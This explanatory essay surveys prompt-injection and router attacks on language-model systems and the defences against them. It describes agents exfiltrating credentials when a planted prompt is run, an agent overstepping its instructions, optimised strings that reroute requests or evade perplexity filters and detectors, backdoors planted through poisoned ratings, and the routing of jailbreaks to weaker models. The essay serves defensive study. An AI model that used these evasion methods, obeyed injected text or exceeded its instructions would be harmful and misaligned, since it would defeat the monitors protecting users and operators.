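VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* compares what two companies disclosed in spring 2026. Anthropic gave attack success rates per attempt and per scenario. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 had one section on injection, which covered known attacks against connectors, the links between the model and outside services. In an earlier comparison, VentureBeat found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 didn't show how attack success changes over repeated attempts. Google's card for Gemini 3 claimed increased resistance to injection but only reported improvements over older models. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes Google DeepMind's earlier work on this problem.

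A company that publishes a 31.5% failure rate can look worse than one that publishes nothing, so it helps to have the same attacks run against everyone's models. Gray Swan built such a test with the UK and US governments' AI testing institutes and several developers. It uses 1,130 attacks from a public competition, chosen because they worked on many models. Anthropic reports these success rates:

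| Model | One attempt | Within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | not stated | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 3.1% | 20.0% |

Anthropic ran its own models without guards and the others through their public services, which may have had guards, so this difference doesn't obviously favour Claude. But Anthropic chose to publish the comparison, and the attacks were fixed in advance, so the ranking might change if someone adapted them to each model.

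The published figures are also weak evidence of how much harm real users face. Anthropic was still setting up a bounty programme for live attacks on Opus 5 when it released the card. The card's injection results don't include how often the guards interrupted ordinary work in the same tests, which makes the zeros in the browser column harder to judge. Anthropic says auto mode in its coding product blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and misses about 17% of actions in which the agent oversteps its instructions. The 17% figure concerns the agent's own mistakes, so it isn't a miss rate for injections.

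Anthropic also describes an attack that these benchmarks wouldn't cover. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher emailed an employee a prompt and asked them to run it in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Most of the prompt was routine setup, but one step had the agent read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. The employee ran it, and the agent sent the credentials in 24 of 25 repetitions. Anthropic's guards and training rely on what the user wants, and here the user had entered the instructions. Anthropic concluded that only limits outside the model, such as blocking the outgoing connection, would have stopped the attack.

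## Can routers be manipulated, and does training protect them?

An attacker can also try to change which model receives a request. The email assistant's router sorts requests by difficulty, so adding text that makes an easy request look hard raises the company's bill. An attacker can also disguise a dangerous request as an easy one, which the router may then send to a model that refuses less often.

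### How a cost router decides

A typical cost router has a small scoring model and a threshold τ. The scoring model reads a request x and outputs S(x), an estimate of how much the request needs the strong, expensive model. The router sends the request to the strong model if S(x) reaches τ, and to the weak one otherwise.

The operator chooses the threshold τ by scoring a sample of typical requests. To send 20% of traffic to the strong model, the operator sets τ to the score that 20% of the sample reaches. This works only if later requests resemble the sample. In *Rerouting LLM Routers*, Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025) set thresholds on chat questions so that half would go to the strong model. With the same thresholds, about 98% of school maths and multiple-choice questions went to the strong model, so they had to set new thresholds for each kind of question.

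They studied four open-source routers from a project called RouteLLM, which learned from people's preferences between different models' answers:

- A similarity router finds past questions that resemble the new one and checks which model did better on them.
- A matrix router represents the request and each model as lists of numbers, and calculates from these how well each model will do.
- A classifier router is a small encoder, like Prompt Guard, that predicts which model will give the better answer.
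- A language-model router is a version of Llama 3 8B trained to rate from 1 to 5 how difficult the request is.

Suppose a request costs 10 on the strong model and 1 on the weak one, and the router sends 20% of requests to the strong model. The mean cost per request is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.8. An attacker who gets every request sent to the strong model raises the mean to 10, about 3.6 times as much.

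Some attackers may want to run up the company's costs, while others may want the strong model at a discount. If the company charges 4 per request, it earns 1.2 on an average honest request and loses 6 on each request from an attacker.

If attackers send 5% of the traffic, the mean cost rises 13%, from 2.8 to 3.16. The operator could bring it back to 2.8 by raising τ until only 20% of all traffic goes to the strong model again. But if the attackers' requests still score above the new threshold, they take up a quarter of the strong model's traffic. The share of honest requests that reach it then falls from 20% to 15.8%, so honest customers get worse answers.

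### One added text for any request

Shafran and colleagues looked for a short text that would raise the router's score for any request it was added to. Their search started with ten identical tokens, repeatedly tried random replacements for one of them, and kept whichever version scored highest. It needed only the router's scores and took about half an hour or less on average. The search didn't use any particular request, so an attacker could put the same text in front of every request.

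The table shows how often the added text moved a request from the weak model to the strong one when the attacker had access to the router:

| Router | Chat questions | Multiple choice | School maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 100% | 90% | 98% |
| Matrix | 100% | 78% | 100% |
| Classifier | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Language model | 73% | 95% | 94% |

The added text didn't make the answers worse. With GPT-4 as the strong model, the share of correct maths answers rose from 62–68% to 85–90%, because more questions reached GPT-4. A few answers included a comment on the jumbled characters before addressing the question.

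An attacker without access to a router can build the text on a different router and reuse it. Across the four routers, this moved an average of about 70% of weak-model requests to the strong model with ten added tokens and 84% with fifty. On multiple-choice questions, the share ranged from 16% to 82% depending on the pair of routers. All four were trained on the same data, which probably helped the attack transfer.

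The commercial routers are a better test of an outsider's chances. Shafran and colleagues tried 40 texts built on the open-source routers against three services, without adjusting them:

- On Unify, the texts moved between 79% and 91% of weak-model requests on average, depending on which open-source router they came from. The cost rose by a factor of about 1.7.
- On NotDiamond, they moved only 15–21%. This service already sent 82% of ordinary requests to the strong model, so there was also less for an attacker to gain.
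- On OpenRouter, nine of the 40 texts sent every request to GPT-4o, which raised the cost of 72 questions from $0.03 to $0.25. The others had no effect.

These services may have changed since the tests in late 2024. The OpenRouter average can also mislead, because an attacker can try all 40 texts once and keep one that works. By April 2026, attackers could also use several open routers to imitate a hidden one and optimise a text against the whole group. This significantly increased the share of requests going to expensive models on both open-source and commercial systems.

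*Life-Cycle Routing Vulnerabilities of LLM Router* (Lin, Ji and colleagues, 2025) compared types of router and found that those built on deep neural networks were the easiest to attack, with success rates of up to 72.77%. Routers without trained parameters, such as the similarity router, were the most robust. That ranking seems to depend on the attack, because Shafran and colleagues rerouted 90–100% of the requests that the similarity router would have sent to the weak model. The ranking alone is therefore not enough for a company to choose a router.

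Lin and colleagues also attacked the training data. RouteLLM's routers learn from public ratings of models' answers, so an attacker can submit dishonest ratings for requests that contain a chosen phrase. The router then learns to send any request with that phrase to the model the attacker wants. This attack, called a backdoor, worked up to 97.93% of the time. Retraining on fresh public ratings could make a router less safe if nobody checks where the ratings came from.

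### Misleading a score is different from giving an instruction

Prompt injection in the strict sense makes a model follow the attacker's instructions. A scoring router can only output a number, so it can't follow instructions. The added text instead skews its estimate of how hard the request is, much as altered pixels cause an image classifier to misidentify a digit.

Shafran and colleagues also tested whether plain instructions would work. Before each question, they added an instruction to treat it as complex, using one of four wordings. On the matrix router, none of the wordings moved any questions up to the strong model, and they moved between 31% and 100% of the strong model's questions down to the weak one. On the classifier router, one wording moved at least 98% of the weak model's questions up on all three question sets, while another moved none up on two of the sets.

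The four wordings of the instruction had different effects, which suggests that the routers weren't following its meaning. They were probably reacting to whatever the words resembled in their training data. Even the language-model router, which could in principle follow an instruction but had been trained only to give a rating, switched at most 55% of weak-model requests to the strong model, and often far fewer.

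Adding ten random tokens, without searching for effective ones, moved between 6% and 97% of weak-model requests to the strong model, depending on the router and the questions. A router can therefore make expensive mistakes without an attacker, for instance when an employee pastes an error log into a simple question.

This difference matters for defence because a guard trained to recognise instructions has little to detect in a string of tokens that contains none. *RerouteGuard* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested the first Prompt Guard and a small Llama Guard model on texts that mislead routers. Prompt Guard flagged at least 87% of them, but it also flagged nearly all the ordinary requests. Llama Guard did about as well as guessing.

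### Why filtering improbable text failed

The optimised texts look like gibberish, so a filter that measures how natural a text is should catch them. The usual measure is perplexity:

PPL = exp( −(1/N) · Σ_i ln p_i )

Here N is the number of tokens and p_i is the probability a language model assigns to token i given the tokens before it. If every token has probability 1/50, the perplexity is 50. Odd text has less probable tokens and therefore a higher perplexity.

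Shafran and colleagues used GPT-2, an old and cheap model, to calculate it. In one test on maths questions, a filter that flagged anything above 55 caught 97% of the altered requests and only 3% of the ordinary ones. They then changed the search to look for the text c with the highest value of:

S(c) − α · |PPL(c) − ρ|

The target ρ is the average perplexity of ordinary requests, and α, set to 0.01, is the penalty per point of distance from ρ. In an invented example where ρ is 40, a text with a router score of 0.9 and a perplexity of 300 gets 0.9 − 2.6 = −1.7. A text with a router score of 0.7 and a perplexity of 50 gets 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6, so it ranks higher. The target is the average rather than the lowest possible perplexity because unusually predictable text would stand out too.

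In the same test, the filter now caught none of the altered requests. Across ten added texts, its average AUC on maths questions was 0.66 to 0.71, so it still separated altered from unaltered requests somewhat better than chance. The attack became weaker but still rerouted 51–100% of weak-model requests, depending on the router and the questions. The filter had looked excellent before the attacker took it into account, just as PIGuard had looked excellent against AgentDojo's standard attack.

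A router's defences also have to be cheap, because the router exists to save money. A language model could judge whether each request looks natural, or rewrite it to remove odd strings, but either would add a model call to every request. Rewriting may also change the meaning of the request.

Shafran and colleagues instead suggest monitoring what share of each user's requests goes to the strong model. If 20% of requests normally go there, the probability that ten independent requests from one user all do is about one in ten million (0.2^10). But a user with genuinely difficult requests would show the same pattern, and an attacker can open new accounts before the operator has seen enough requests to judge.

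### Sending harmful requests to a weaker model

The attacks so far steer requests to the strong model. Zhang and colleagues also tested steering them to the weak model, which can make a jailbreak easier if the weak model refuses less often. They used RouteLLM's four routers, with GPT-4o as the strong model and Mixtral 8x7B as the weak one. They asked each of 50 harmful questions directly and through four kinds of jailbreak, for a total of 250 prompts.

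GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 10.4% of these prompts and Mixtral to 76%. Each router was set to send half of the prompts to each model, which should produce harmful answers about 43% of the time (0.5 × 10.4% + 0.5 × 76%). The measured rates were between 40% and 45%. A company that switched from GPT-4o alone to such a router to save money would therefore get about four times as many harmful answers, even if nobody attacked the router.

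The table shows what happened when the attacker could see the router's scores and optimised a text to lower them:

| Router | Requests moved to the weak model | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 44.8% | 45.2% | 58.9% |
| Matrix | 92.4% | 42.8% | 73.4% |
| Classifier | 23.4% | 45.2% | 52.4% |
| Language model | 8.7% | 40.4% | 39.5% |

The matrix router did by far the worst, with a harmful-answer rate close to Mixtral's own. The attack backfired slightly on the language-model router. Zhang and colleagues suggest that odd tokens tend to make a request look harder, when the attacker wants it to look easy. A fluent text that GPT-4o wrote after reading examples of suitable requests worked better on that router, raising its harmful-answer rate to 50.8%.

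A router may also send harmful requests to the weak model without being attacked. *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (2025) used AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, to test routers that choose between GPT-4o and the much smaller Mistral 7B. Most of the requests went to Mistral, which saved money but raised the attack success rate. This is unsurprising because a harmful question can be short and simple, and a cost router chooses a model based only on difficulty.

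Zhang and colleagues also describe a 2025 report by the security company Adversa AI on OpenAI's GPT-5, which has a router that picks a model for each request. According to the report, adding a short phrase that asked for speed led the router to send a harmful request to a faster, less secure model, which answered it. Zhang and colleagues give no success rate, so it's hard to tell how reliable the trick was. Unlike the optimised strings, such a phrase could come from an honest user, and a router that considers users' preferences is supposed to respond to it.

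### A guard used as a router

A safety fallback sends flagged requests to the weaker model because the strong model could give more dangerous help. An attacker who wants help with a weapon therefore wants the request to look harmless enough to stay with the strong model. Against a cost router, an attacker may instead want the request to go to the weaker model.

If the guard misses a dangerous request, the most capable model receives it, and only that model's own training and any later checks can prevent a harmful answer. If the guard flags a harmless request, the user gets a weaker answer. This does less harm than refusing the request outright, so the operator can set the guard to flag requests at a lower level of suspicion.

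Let p be the probability that a request is dangerous. Let m be the harm if the strong model receives a dangerous request, h the harm if the weak model receives it, and f the loss when a harmless request gets the weaker answer. Switching to the weak model makes sense when:

p · (m − h) > (1 − p) · f

which is the same as p > f / (m − h + f), as long as h is smaller than m. With invented values of m = 100, h = 20 and f = 2, the guard should switch whenever p is above 2.4%. If it blocked requests instead, h would be 0, but a harmless user would get nothing, so f might be 10. The guard should then act only above 9.1%.

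The calculation depends heavily on h. If the weak model can do nearly as much harm, say h = 95, the threshold for switching rises to 29% and most of the benefit disappears. Mixtral's results show that a less capable model may also be much more willing to answer. The operator should therefore test how much the fallback model actually helps with dangerous requests, because a high refusal rate on the strong model is weak evidence about the fallback.

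The threshold is also reliable only if p is accurate, and an attacker will try to lower p. A fallback needs the same kind of guard as the jailbreak guards that Anthropic trained from a written policy, and differs only in what happens after a flag. A fallback is less suited to prompt injection, because a weaker model may be more likely to obey the stranger's email and can forward the sales figures just as easily as a stronger one. Switching models helps only if the fallback model also has fewer permissions.

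The consequences of a switch depend on how people use the model. In a chat app, the provider can show a notice, and a user who gets a disappointing answer can rephrase the question. A program that calls the model through an API (an interface for software) may process thousands of requests with nobody reading the answers. If the reply doesn't include the name of the model that wrote it, the developer may notice only that quality has dropped.

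Shafran and colleagues had a similar problem with Martian, a fourth commercial router. Its replies didn't identify the model, and they didn't change when the team listed different models as options. The team concluded that Martian was apparently ignoring the list and excluded the router from the results. A developer who relies on a fallback in an API should therefore record which model answered each request and test the program on both models.

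### Routers that can be instructed

A tool or agent router is often a language model. It reads a request and a list of descriptions, such as "searches the calendar" or "pays approved invoices", and writes the name of the tool or agent that fits. Such a router can follow instructions, so it can be prompt-injected in the strict sense. An attacker's text can reach it in two ways.

The first way is through the content the router handles. Suppose the email assistant's router reads each incoming message to decide which agent should deal with it. The stranger's email could claim to be an approved invoice that belongs with the payments agent. The message would then reach an agent that has permission to make a payment, even though the employee never asked for one.

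The second is through the tool descriptions. If the company lets its assistant choose from tools made by outsiders, a dishonest supplier could describe their tool as the right choice for almost everything. The router would read the description with every request, so it would work like the universal text against cost routers. The supplier wouldn't need to send anyone an email, and once chosen, the tool would receive whatever the assistant passed to it.

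The closest evidence comes from Nasr and colleagues' attacks in AgentDojo, which usually succeeded by getting an agent to choose a tool that the user's request didn't call for. The content an agent reads can therefore manipulate its choice of tool. However, these tests measure the whole agent, so they don't separate the choice of tool from the steps that follow. The attacks also came through tool results rather than tool descriptions.

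A separate router should be somewhat harder to exploit than a full agent. If the software accepts only a name from a fixed list, an injection can make the router pick the wrong tool but can't make it write the details of a payment. The attacker must also mislead the agent that receives the message. This may be easy, though, because the payments agent is set up to handle messages about payments, and coming from the router makes this one look legitimate.

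### Training a detector for rerouting attacks

Zhang and colleagues built RerouteGuard, a detector that reads each request before the router does and blocks those with text added to mislead the router. They motivate it with an average attack success rate of over 80% on the four routers, but this figure fits only the attacks that push requests up to the strong model. Attacks that pushed harmful requests down succeeded about 33% of the time, averaged over all the combinations in their results.

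The ordinary training examples came from 11,557 real questions that all four routers classified as easy. To create the attacks, the team put added texts in front of these questions, generating 50 texts with each of three methods. The first method used the router's gradients, the second used its scores, and the third had GPT-4o write a fluent text without access to the router. For each method, 30 texts went into training, ten into validation and ten into the test.

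The detector learns from pairs of requests, where the correct answer is whether both belong to the same class, ordinary or attacked. Some pairs consist of a question and the same question with an attack text in front, so the detector can't rely on the topic. An encoder turns each request into a list of numbers, and training uses two losses. One penalises wrong answers about pairs. The other, called a contrastive loss, pulls requests of the same class together and pushes the two classes apart. In its simplest form, for a request a, another request b of the same class and a request c of the other class, it is:

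L = −ln( e^(s_ab/t) / (e^(s_ab/t) + e^(s_ac/t)) )

Here s_ab and s_ac measure how similar the encoder's lists are, and t controls how strongly the loss reacts to differences. If t and both similarities are 0.5, the loss is 0.69. If training raises s_ab to 0.8 and lowers s_ac to 0.2, the loss falls to 0.26. The full version compares each request with many others and gives extra weight to pairs that the detector gets wrong.

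In use, the detector compares a new request with four ordinary questions from the training data and blocks it if at least three comparisons indicate an attack. If each comparison wrongly indicated an attack 5% of the time and the errors were independent, the detector would block only about 0.05% of ordinary requests. But all four comparisons involve the same new request, so a request that looks odd in one comparison will probably look odd in the others.

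The comparison method worked much better on unfamiliar harmless text. A detector trained to judge single requests did well on open-ended questions like those in its training data, but it flagged over 85% of ordinary maths and multiple-choice questions. The detector trained on pairs classified both almost perfectly. Changing the training objective also made a large difference when Shah and colleagues trained on fixed injections in two ways. Taking a majority vote of the four routers did nothing to stop the attacks.

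Zhang and colleagues report that RerouteGuard's detection rate is over 99% in their abstract and 100% in their conclusion, and that its false positive rate is below 2.5% in the introduction and below 4% in the conclusion. The detection figures may differ only through rounding, but the gap in false positive rates matters more. On 11,421 honest questions that all four routers rated hard, the detector's accuracy was 96%, which implies that it flagged about 450 of them. A cost router is supposed to send these questions to the strong model, but RerouteGuard would block them.

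### Unfamiliar and adaptive attacks on RerouteGuard

The test used added texts that were absent from training but came from the same three methods. The results show that the detector had learned more than a list of 90 texts, but not how it would handle a fourth method, such as a language model that writes fluent additions and revises them after seeing the scores. GPT-4o wrote the fluent texts in the test without any feedback. The four test sets also leave out the harmful prompts, so the results don't show whether the detector would stop an attacker who tries to get a jailbreak routed to a weaker model.

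The team did test two attacks that adapt to the detector. In the first, the attacker saw scores from both the router and the detector, and searched for a text t that maximised:

P(t) − 0.5 · G(t)

P(t) is the router's estimate that the request needs the strong model, and G(t) is the detector's estimate of the probability that the text is an attack. These attacks succeeded 80–100% of the time without the detector and never succeeded with it. When the attacker used gradients from both the router and the detector, the attacks succeeded 26–32% of the time, depending on the router.

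The result of zero may reflect the search more than the detector. The first attacker optimised the added text on its own, but the detector judged that text together with a question. The second attacker optimised the two together and evaded the detector. An attacker who sees only scores could do the same, without extra access, by trying each candidate text on a few real questions.

The second attack may also have been weaker than it could have been. Its loss, as printed, has the same sign problem as Jia and colleagues'. The code probably used the correct sign, since success against the detector rose from zero to about 29%. But the team tried only one way of balancing the two goals, and a better one might raise the rate further.

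The detector lowers the attack's success rate from 86–99% to about 29% and adds nine milliseconds per request. That could be well worth the delay for a company that mainly wants to control costs. It would be less reassuring for a system in which one wrong route gives a stranger access to the payments agent.

### Training the router itself

RerouteGuard hardens a guard in front of the router without changing the router itself. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Shafran and colleagues retrained a router on attacks, so their experiments don't show whether adversarial training would protect one. Both teams worked mainly with the same four RouteLLM routers, and Zhang and colleagues tested their own detector. There is much less evidence about routers than about injection guards, where several outside teams have attacked the same products.

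Training may help protect routers, because attacked requests are easier to label than rewritten injections. A developer can add a string of meaningless tokens to a question and keep the original label, since the tokens don't change how hard the question is. The correct label also stays the same for a tool router. If an employee asks for a summary, the summariser is still the right tool, whatever a stranger has written in an email.

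But the classifiers that Howe and colleagues trained on optimised strings stayed vulnerable to tokens added at the start of the text. Shafran and colleagues put their added text at the start too, and it worked about as well at the end. A developer would therefore have to train on additions in both positions, and on fluent text as well as odd strings.

Training would not help against an attacker who makes requests actually harder. Someone who wants to run up the company's bill can attach a difficult maths problem to every simple question. Even a perfect router would send the combined request to the strong model, because the maths problem needs it. Changing the labels in the training data would not fix this, so the company would have to limit what each customer can spend.

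## What does a hardened guard cost, and what should not depend on it?

Suppose a guard with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate checks 1,000,000 inputs, of which 100 are attacks. It flags 95 of the attacks. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless inputs, which comes to 9,999 false alarms. A reviewer will therefore find about one attack in every 106 flagged inputs.

### When attacks are rare

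Precision, the share of flagged inputs that really are attacks, depends on how common attacks are:

precision = r · π / (r · π + f · (1 − π))

Here r is recall, f is the false positive rate and π is the share of inputs that are attacks. In the example, precision is 0.9%. Perfect recall would barely change it, but cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would raise precision to 8.7%.

Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025), in *PromptShield*, built a guard for this situation. They start with a false positive rate that an operator could tolerate and then set the threshold to match. Their best guard is a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, trained on 20,000 samples. The table applies two of its settings to the same million inputs:

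| Guard | Attacks caught | False alarms | Precision | Accuracy on a balanced test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% recall, 1% false positives | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 97.0% |
| PromptShield, 65.3% recall, 0.1% false positives | 65 | 1,000 | 6.1% | 82.6% |
| PromptShield, 47.5% recall, 0.05% false positives | 48 | 500 | 8.7% | 73.7% |

A balanced test set contains as many attacks as harmless texts, so a percentage point of recall counts as much as a percentage point of false positives. The guard in the first row looks best on such a set, but in the million inputs, choosing it over PromptShield's 0.1% setting means about 300 more false alarms for each extra attack caught. Accuracy on realistic traffic is also a poor measure, because a guard that never flagged anything would be right 99.99% of the time.

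AUC can mislead in the same way because it averages over thresholds that nobody would use. In Jacob and colleagues' test, the first Prompt Guard had a higher AUC than InjecGuard (0.874 versus 0.765), but it caught fewer attacks at a 1% false positive rate (12.8% versus 20.4%). Prompt Guard was ahead again at 0.1%, so operators should compare guards at the false positive rate they plan to use. Default thresholds can also mislead. Prompt Guard's default of 0.5 flagged 2.9% of harmless inputs, and the team had to raise it to 0.99988 to get close to 1%.

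PromptShield's own figures are probably somewhat optimistic. The team set the thresholds on the same samples it used for the results, and says in hindsight that this was a mistake. It also left out optimised attacks and tool calls.

How much a false alarm matters depends on what happens next. If a guard blocks a legitimate email, the company may lose a customer. In Claude Code's auto mode, a block usually means one retry. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent learns why the guard blocked its action and looks for another way. Retrying also gives a hijacked agent another attempt, so after three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system stops and asks the user.

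### Harmless text that looks like an attack

Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, tested guards on 339 harmless sentences that contain words typical of attacks, such as "ignore". They chose words that rank much higher in collections of attacks than in ordinary prompts. They then had a language model write sentences with one, two or three of these words, and checked that every sentence was harmless. A typical one might be "Is it safe to ignore this warning in my code?"

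The table also gives results on other harmless texts and on attacks:

| Guard | Harmless sentences with typical attack words passed | Other harmless texts passed | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard, first version | 0.9% | 26.8% | 97.1% |
| Deepset | 5.3% | 34.1% | 91.5% |
| Fmops | 5.6% | 34.6% | 93.5% |
| ProtectAI, version 2 | 56.6% | 86.2% | 48.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 99.7% | 95.2% | 28.3% |
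| GPT-4o as a judge | 86.7% | 90.8% | 79.1% |
| InjecGuard | 87.3% | 85.7% | 77.4% |

Li and Liu describe the open injection guards as scoring below 60%, close to random guessing. The comparison to guessing fits only ProtectAI's detector, since the other three passed fewer than 6% of the sentences. Guessing is also a poor baseline here, because none of the 339 sentences is an attack and a guard that passed everything would score 100%. Llama Guard 3 scored close to 100%, but it also passed most of the attacks.

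InjecGuard, which its developers later renamed PIGuard, is Li and Liu's attempt to remove the bias. They train it in four steps:

1. They train a guard on public attacks and harmless texts.
2. They give the guard every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any token that it flags reveals a bias.
3. A language model writes 1,000 harmless sentences that contain random combinations of the flagged tokens.
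4. They add these sentences to the data and train the guard again from the beginning.

This is an easy way to find shortcuts that depend on single words, but it can't find ones that depend on a courteous tone or the layout of an email. The training sentences also came from the same language model and prompt as the test sentences, so the 87.3% may overstate how well the guard handles text written by other people.

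InjecGuard still flagged 14.3% of the other harmless texts. At that rate, the company with a million inputs would get about 143,000 false alarms. Its real mail may be easier to classify than those test sets. The company could also raise the threshold for flagging, but the guard would then catch fewer attacks.

### Whether training on attacks causes more false alarms

At one stage of their experiments, Li and Liu added 435 machine-written samples to the guard's training data to cover injections in unusual formats such as spreadsheets and log files. The guard's recall rose from 70.2% to 76.0%, but it passed only 64.3% of harmless sentences containing typical attack words, down from 75.2%. It passed slightly more of the other harmless texts than before, so a developer who tested only on those would have missed the problem.

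Adding the 1,000 harmless sentences and retraining from scratch raised that share to 87.3%, and recall rose slightly further. Training the existing guard on the extra sentences brought the share to only 68.1%.

Other results suggest that the harmless examples matter as much as the attacks. WARD trained on harmless pages alongside each batch of new attacks, and the finished guard flagged at most 0.35% of steps in ordinary web tasks. Jacob and colleagues found that including chat messages in training greatly reduced false alarms on chats, but recall on text from applications fell from 70.9% to 53.7% at their strictest threshold.

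Adversarial training probably causes false alarms when a developer adds only attacks to the training data. Including carefully chosen harmless examples can prevent many of these false alarms, but this sometimes lowers recall. A fairer test would compare a guard's recall before and after adversarial training at the same false positive rate.

### Delay and retraining

In Li and Liu's measurements, InjecGuard took about 15 milliseconds per text, Llama Guard 3 about 0.8 seconds, and GPT-4o almost 8 seconds. But the fast guards are small, and they miss more attacks than larger ones. When Jacob and colleagues trained a 184-million-parameter model on their data, it caught 31.5% of attacks at a 0.1% false positive rate, less than half as many as the 8-billion-parameter version.

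Claude Code saves time by skipping the guard for actions that can't do much damage, such as reading files or editing them inside the project. For everything else, a quick filter makes a yes-or-no decision, and the guard reasons at length only about the actions the filter flags. The filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the second check cut this to 0.4%. But the second check also raised the share of simulated data thefts that got through from 1.8% to 5.7%, because it cleared some that the filter had flagged.

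Updating a guard can undo earlier progress. Anthropic hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to attack Claude Code's auto mode, then strengthened the guard, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in a second test, on attacks Anthropic had never seen, the overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. A developer therefore has to rerun old attacks and harmless samples after every update.

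### Showing the guard less of the attacker's text

An attacker can't address a guard that never receives the attacker's text. The guard in auto mode receives what the user wrote and the action the agent is about to take. Software removes tool results, where planted text arrives, and the agent's comments, which might contain a persuasive excuse. If a planted file leads the agent to send passwords to an outside address, the guard doesn't receive the file, but it can still detect that the user never asked the agent to send them.

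Some of the attacker's words may still reach the guard through the action itself. The guard also can't trace where a value came from. If the agent cancels a job the user never named, the guard can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up.

Anthropic also tried including the agent's comments and the tool results in the guard's input, which made the guard worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's wishes. Showing it only the actions gave the fewest misses but made it block things the user had plainly asked for.

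That leaves the guard to judge whether the user consented. The 17% miss rate mentioned earlier is a rough figure because it represents about nine misses in only 52 real cases. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the guard detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. The email assistant's guard could make the same mistake if the employee says to answer the day's mail and the stranger has written to ask for sales figures.

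Anthropic also commissioned an outside test, in which none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But when the latest Claude models ran without auto mode, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded on average, or less than one in 720. The test is therefore good evidence that the models themselves resist those attacks, but it shows very little about how well the guard works.

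### Checking outputs with ordinary code

A program can check an answer or action against a fixed rule, and no wording in an email will change that rule. Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) tested such a rule in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*. They put three secrets, such as an access code, into a chatbot's system prompt. An attacking model then sent ten messages per round for up to 500 rounds, revising its messages based on the replies.

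The defence that held was a filter that blocks any reply containing text from the system prompt. The team reports no leaks in 15,000 attacks, although the six runs of 5,000 it describes add up to 30,000. A defence that screened incoming messages with fixed patterns and a language model failed first, in round 39. Rules in the prompt lasted between 49 and 277 rounds, depending on their design.

Deep and colleagues conclude that only output filtering works, but their evidence is much narrower:

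- The filter and the scoring both look for exact text. If the chatbot had spelled out a secret letter by letter or put it into a code, the filter would have missed it and the scoring would have counted no leak. The team acknowledges this.
- The attacker typed directly into the chat and wanted words, not actions. The test included no planted emails and no tools.
- When the team combined all the other defences without the filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks scored as leaks, but none scored high enough to contain a secret. The combination therefore protected the secrets themselves in that run.

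Most of the authors work for Swept AI, which sells security testing for AI systems, and the paper recommends its product.

The result is good evidence for filtering known secrets, and even better evidence for leaving them out of prompts, which the team also recommends. The result is less useful for protecting the sales figures, because the company can't list every sentence that would reveal them and employees sometimes have good reason to send them. A rule about the recipient is more practical. Code can guarantee that nothing goes to an address outside the company without approval, though this adds a step to every ordinary reply to a customer. The guard would still have to catch injections that stay within the rule, such as one that makes the assistant give the employee a false summary.

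### Narrower permissions

Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* (2026) describes Tim Kellogg's rule for limiting the damage when an attack succeeds. The rule is that no component should have all three of these risky powers: reading untrusted text, reaching sensitive systems, and changing things or sending data out. The email assistant has all three, since it reads strangers' mail, can find sales figures and can send messages.

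The company could take away the assistant's ability to send. An injection could then make it write a bad draft, but the figures would leave the company only if a person or another component sent them. This protection works even if nothing recognises the attack, but it depends on labelling every tool correctly, and a source that the company trusts may later carry an attacker's text.

A less drastic option uses two agents. The first has no permissions. It reads the untrusted text and fills in a form whose fields accept only fixed types, such as a date or an amount, and no free text. The second agent has permissions and acts on the form. This keeps instructions in the text from reaching the second agent, but a false amount can still get through. Red Hat also notes that the second agent may perform worse because the form leaves out context, and that developers have to design the forms for each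 application.

### Planning before reading

CaMeL, a 2025 system from Google DeepMind, divides the work between two language models and a program that tracks data. A planning model reads only the user's request, and a quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a request to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder about a meeting:

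1. The planning model writes a short program to fetch the email, extract the address and send the reminder. It never sees the email.
2. CaMeL runs the program. The quarantined model reads the email and returns an address.
3. CaMeL tags the address as untrusted, because it came from the email.
4. Before sending, ordinary code checks a policy, for example that the recipient must be a known contact. If the address fails, the user can decide whether to approve it.

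The email can't add a step that forwards sales figures, because the program was complete before any model read the email. This guarantee holds even for attacks nobody has thought of. But the email could still make the quarantined model return the stranger's address instead of Bob's. Only the policy prevents that, and someone has to write and maintain it.

The user's approval is a weak last check. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use Claude Code and replaced one of its permission requests with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% rejected it, and the share fell to about 5% among testers who had already answered at least 50 requests. Claude Code's auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so employees might be more careful, but users who are asked constantly will probably answer carelessly.

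CaMeL also makes agents less useful. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built systems where a coordinating agent passes work to specialised ones, and ran CaMeL in every agent. On a set of professional tasks, the success rate fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, CaMeL cut the attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%.

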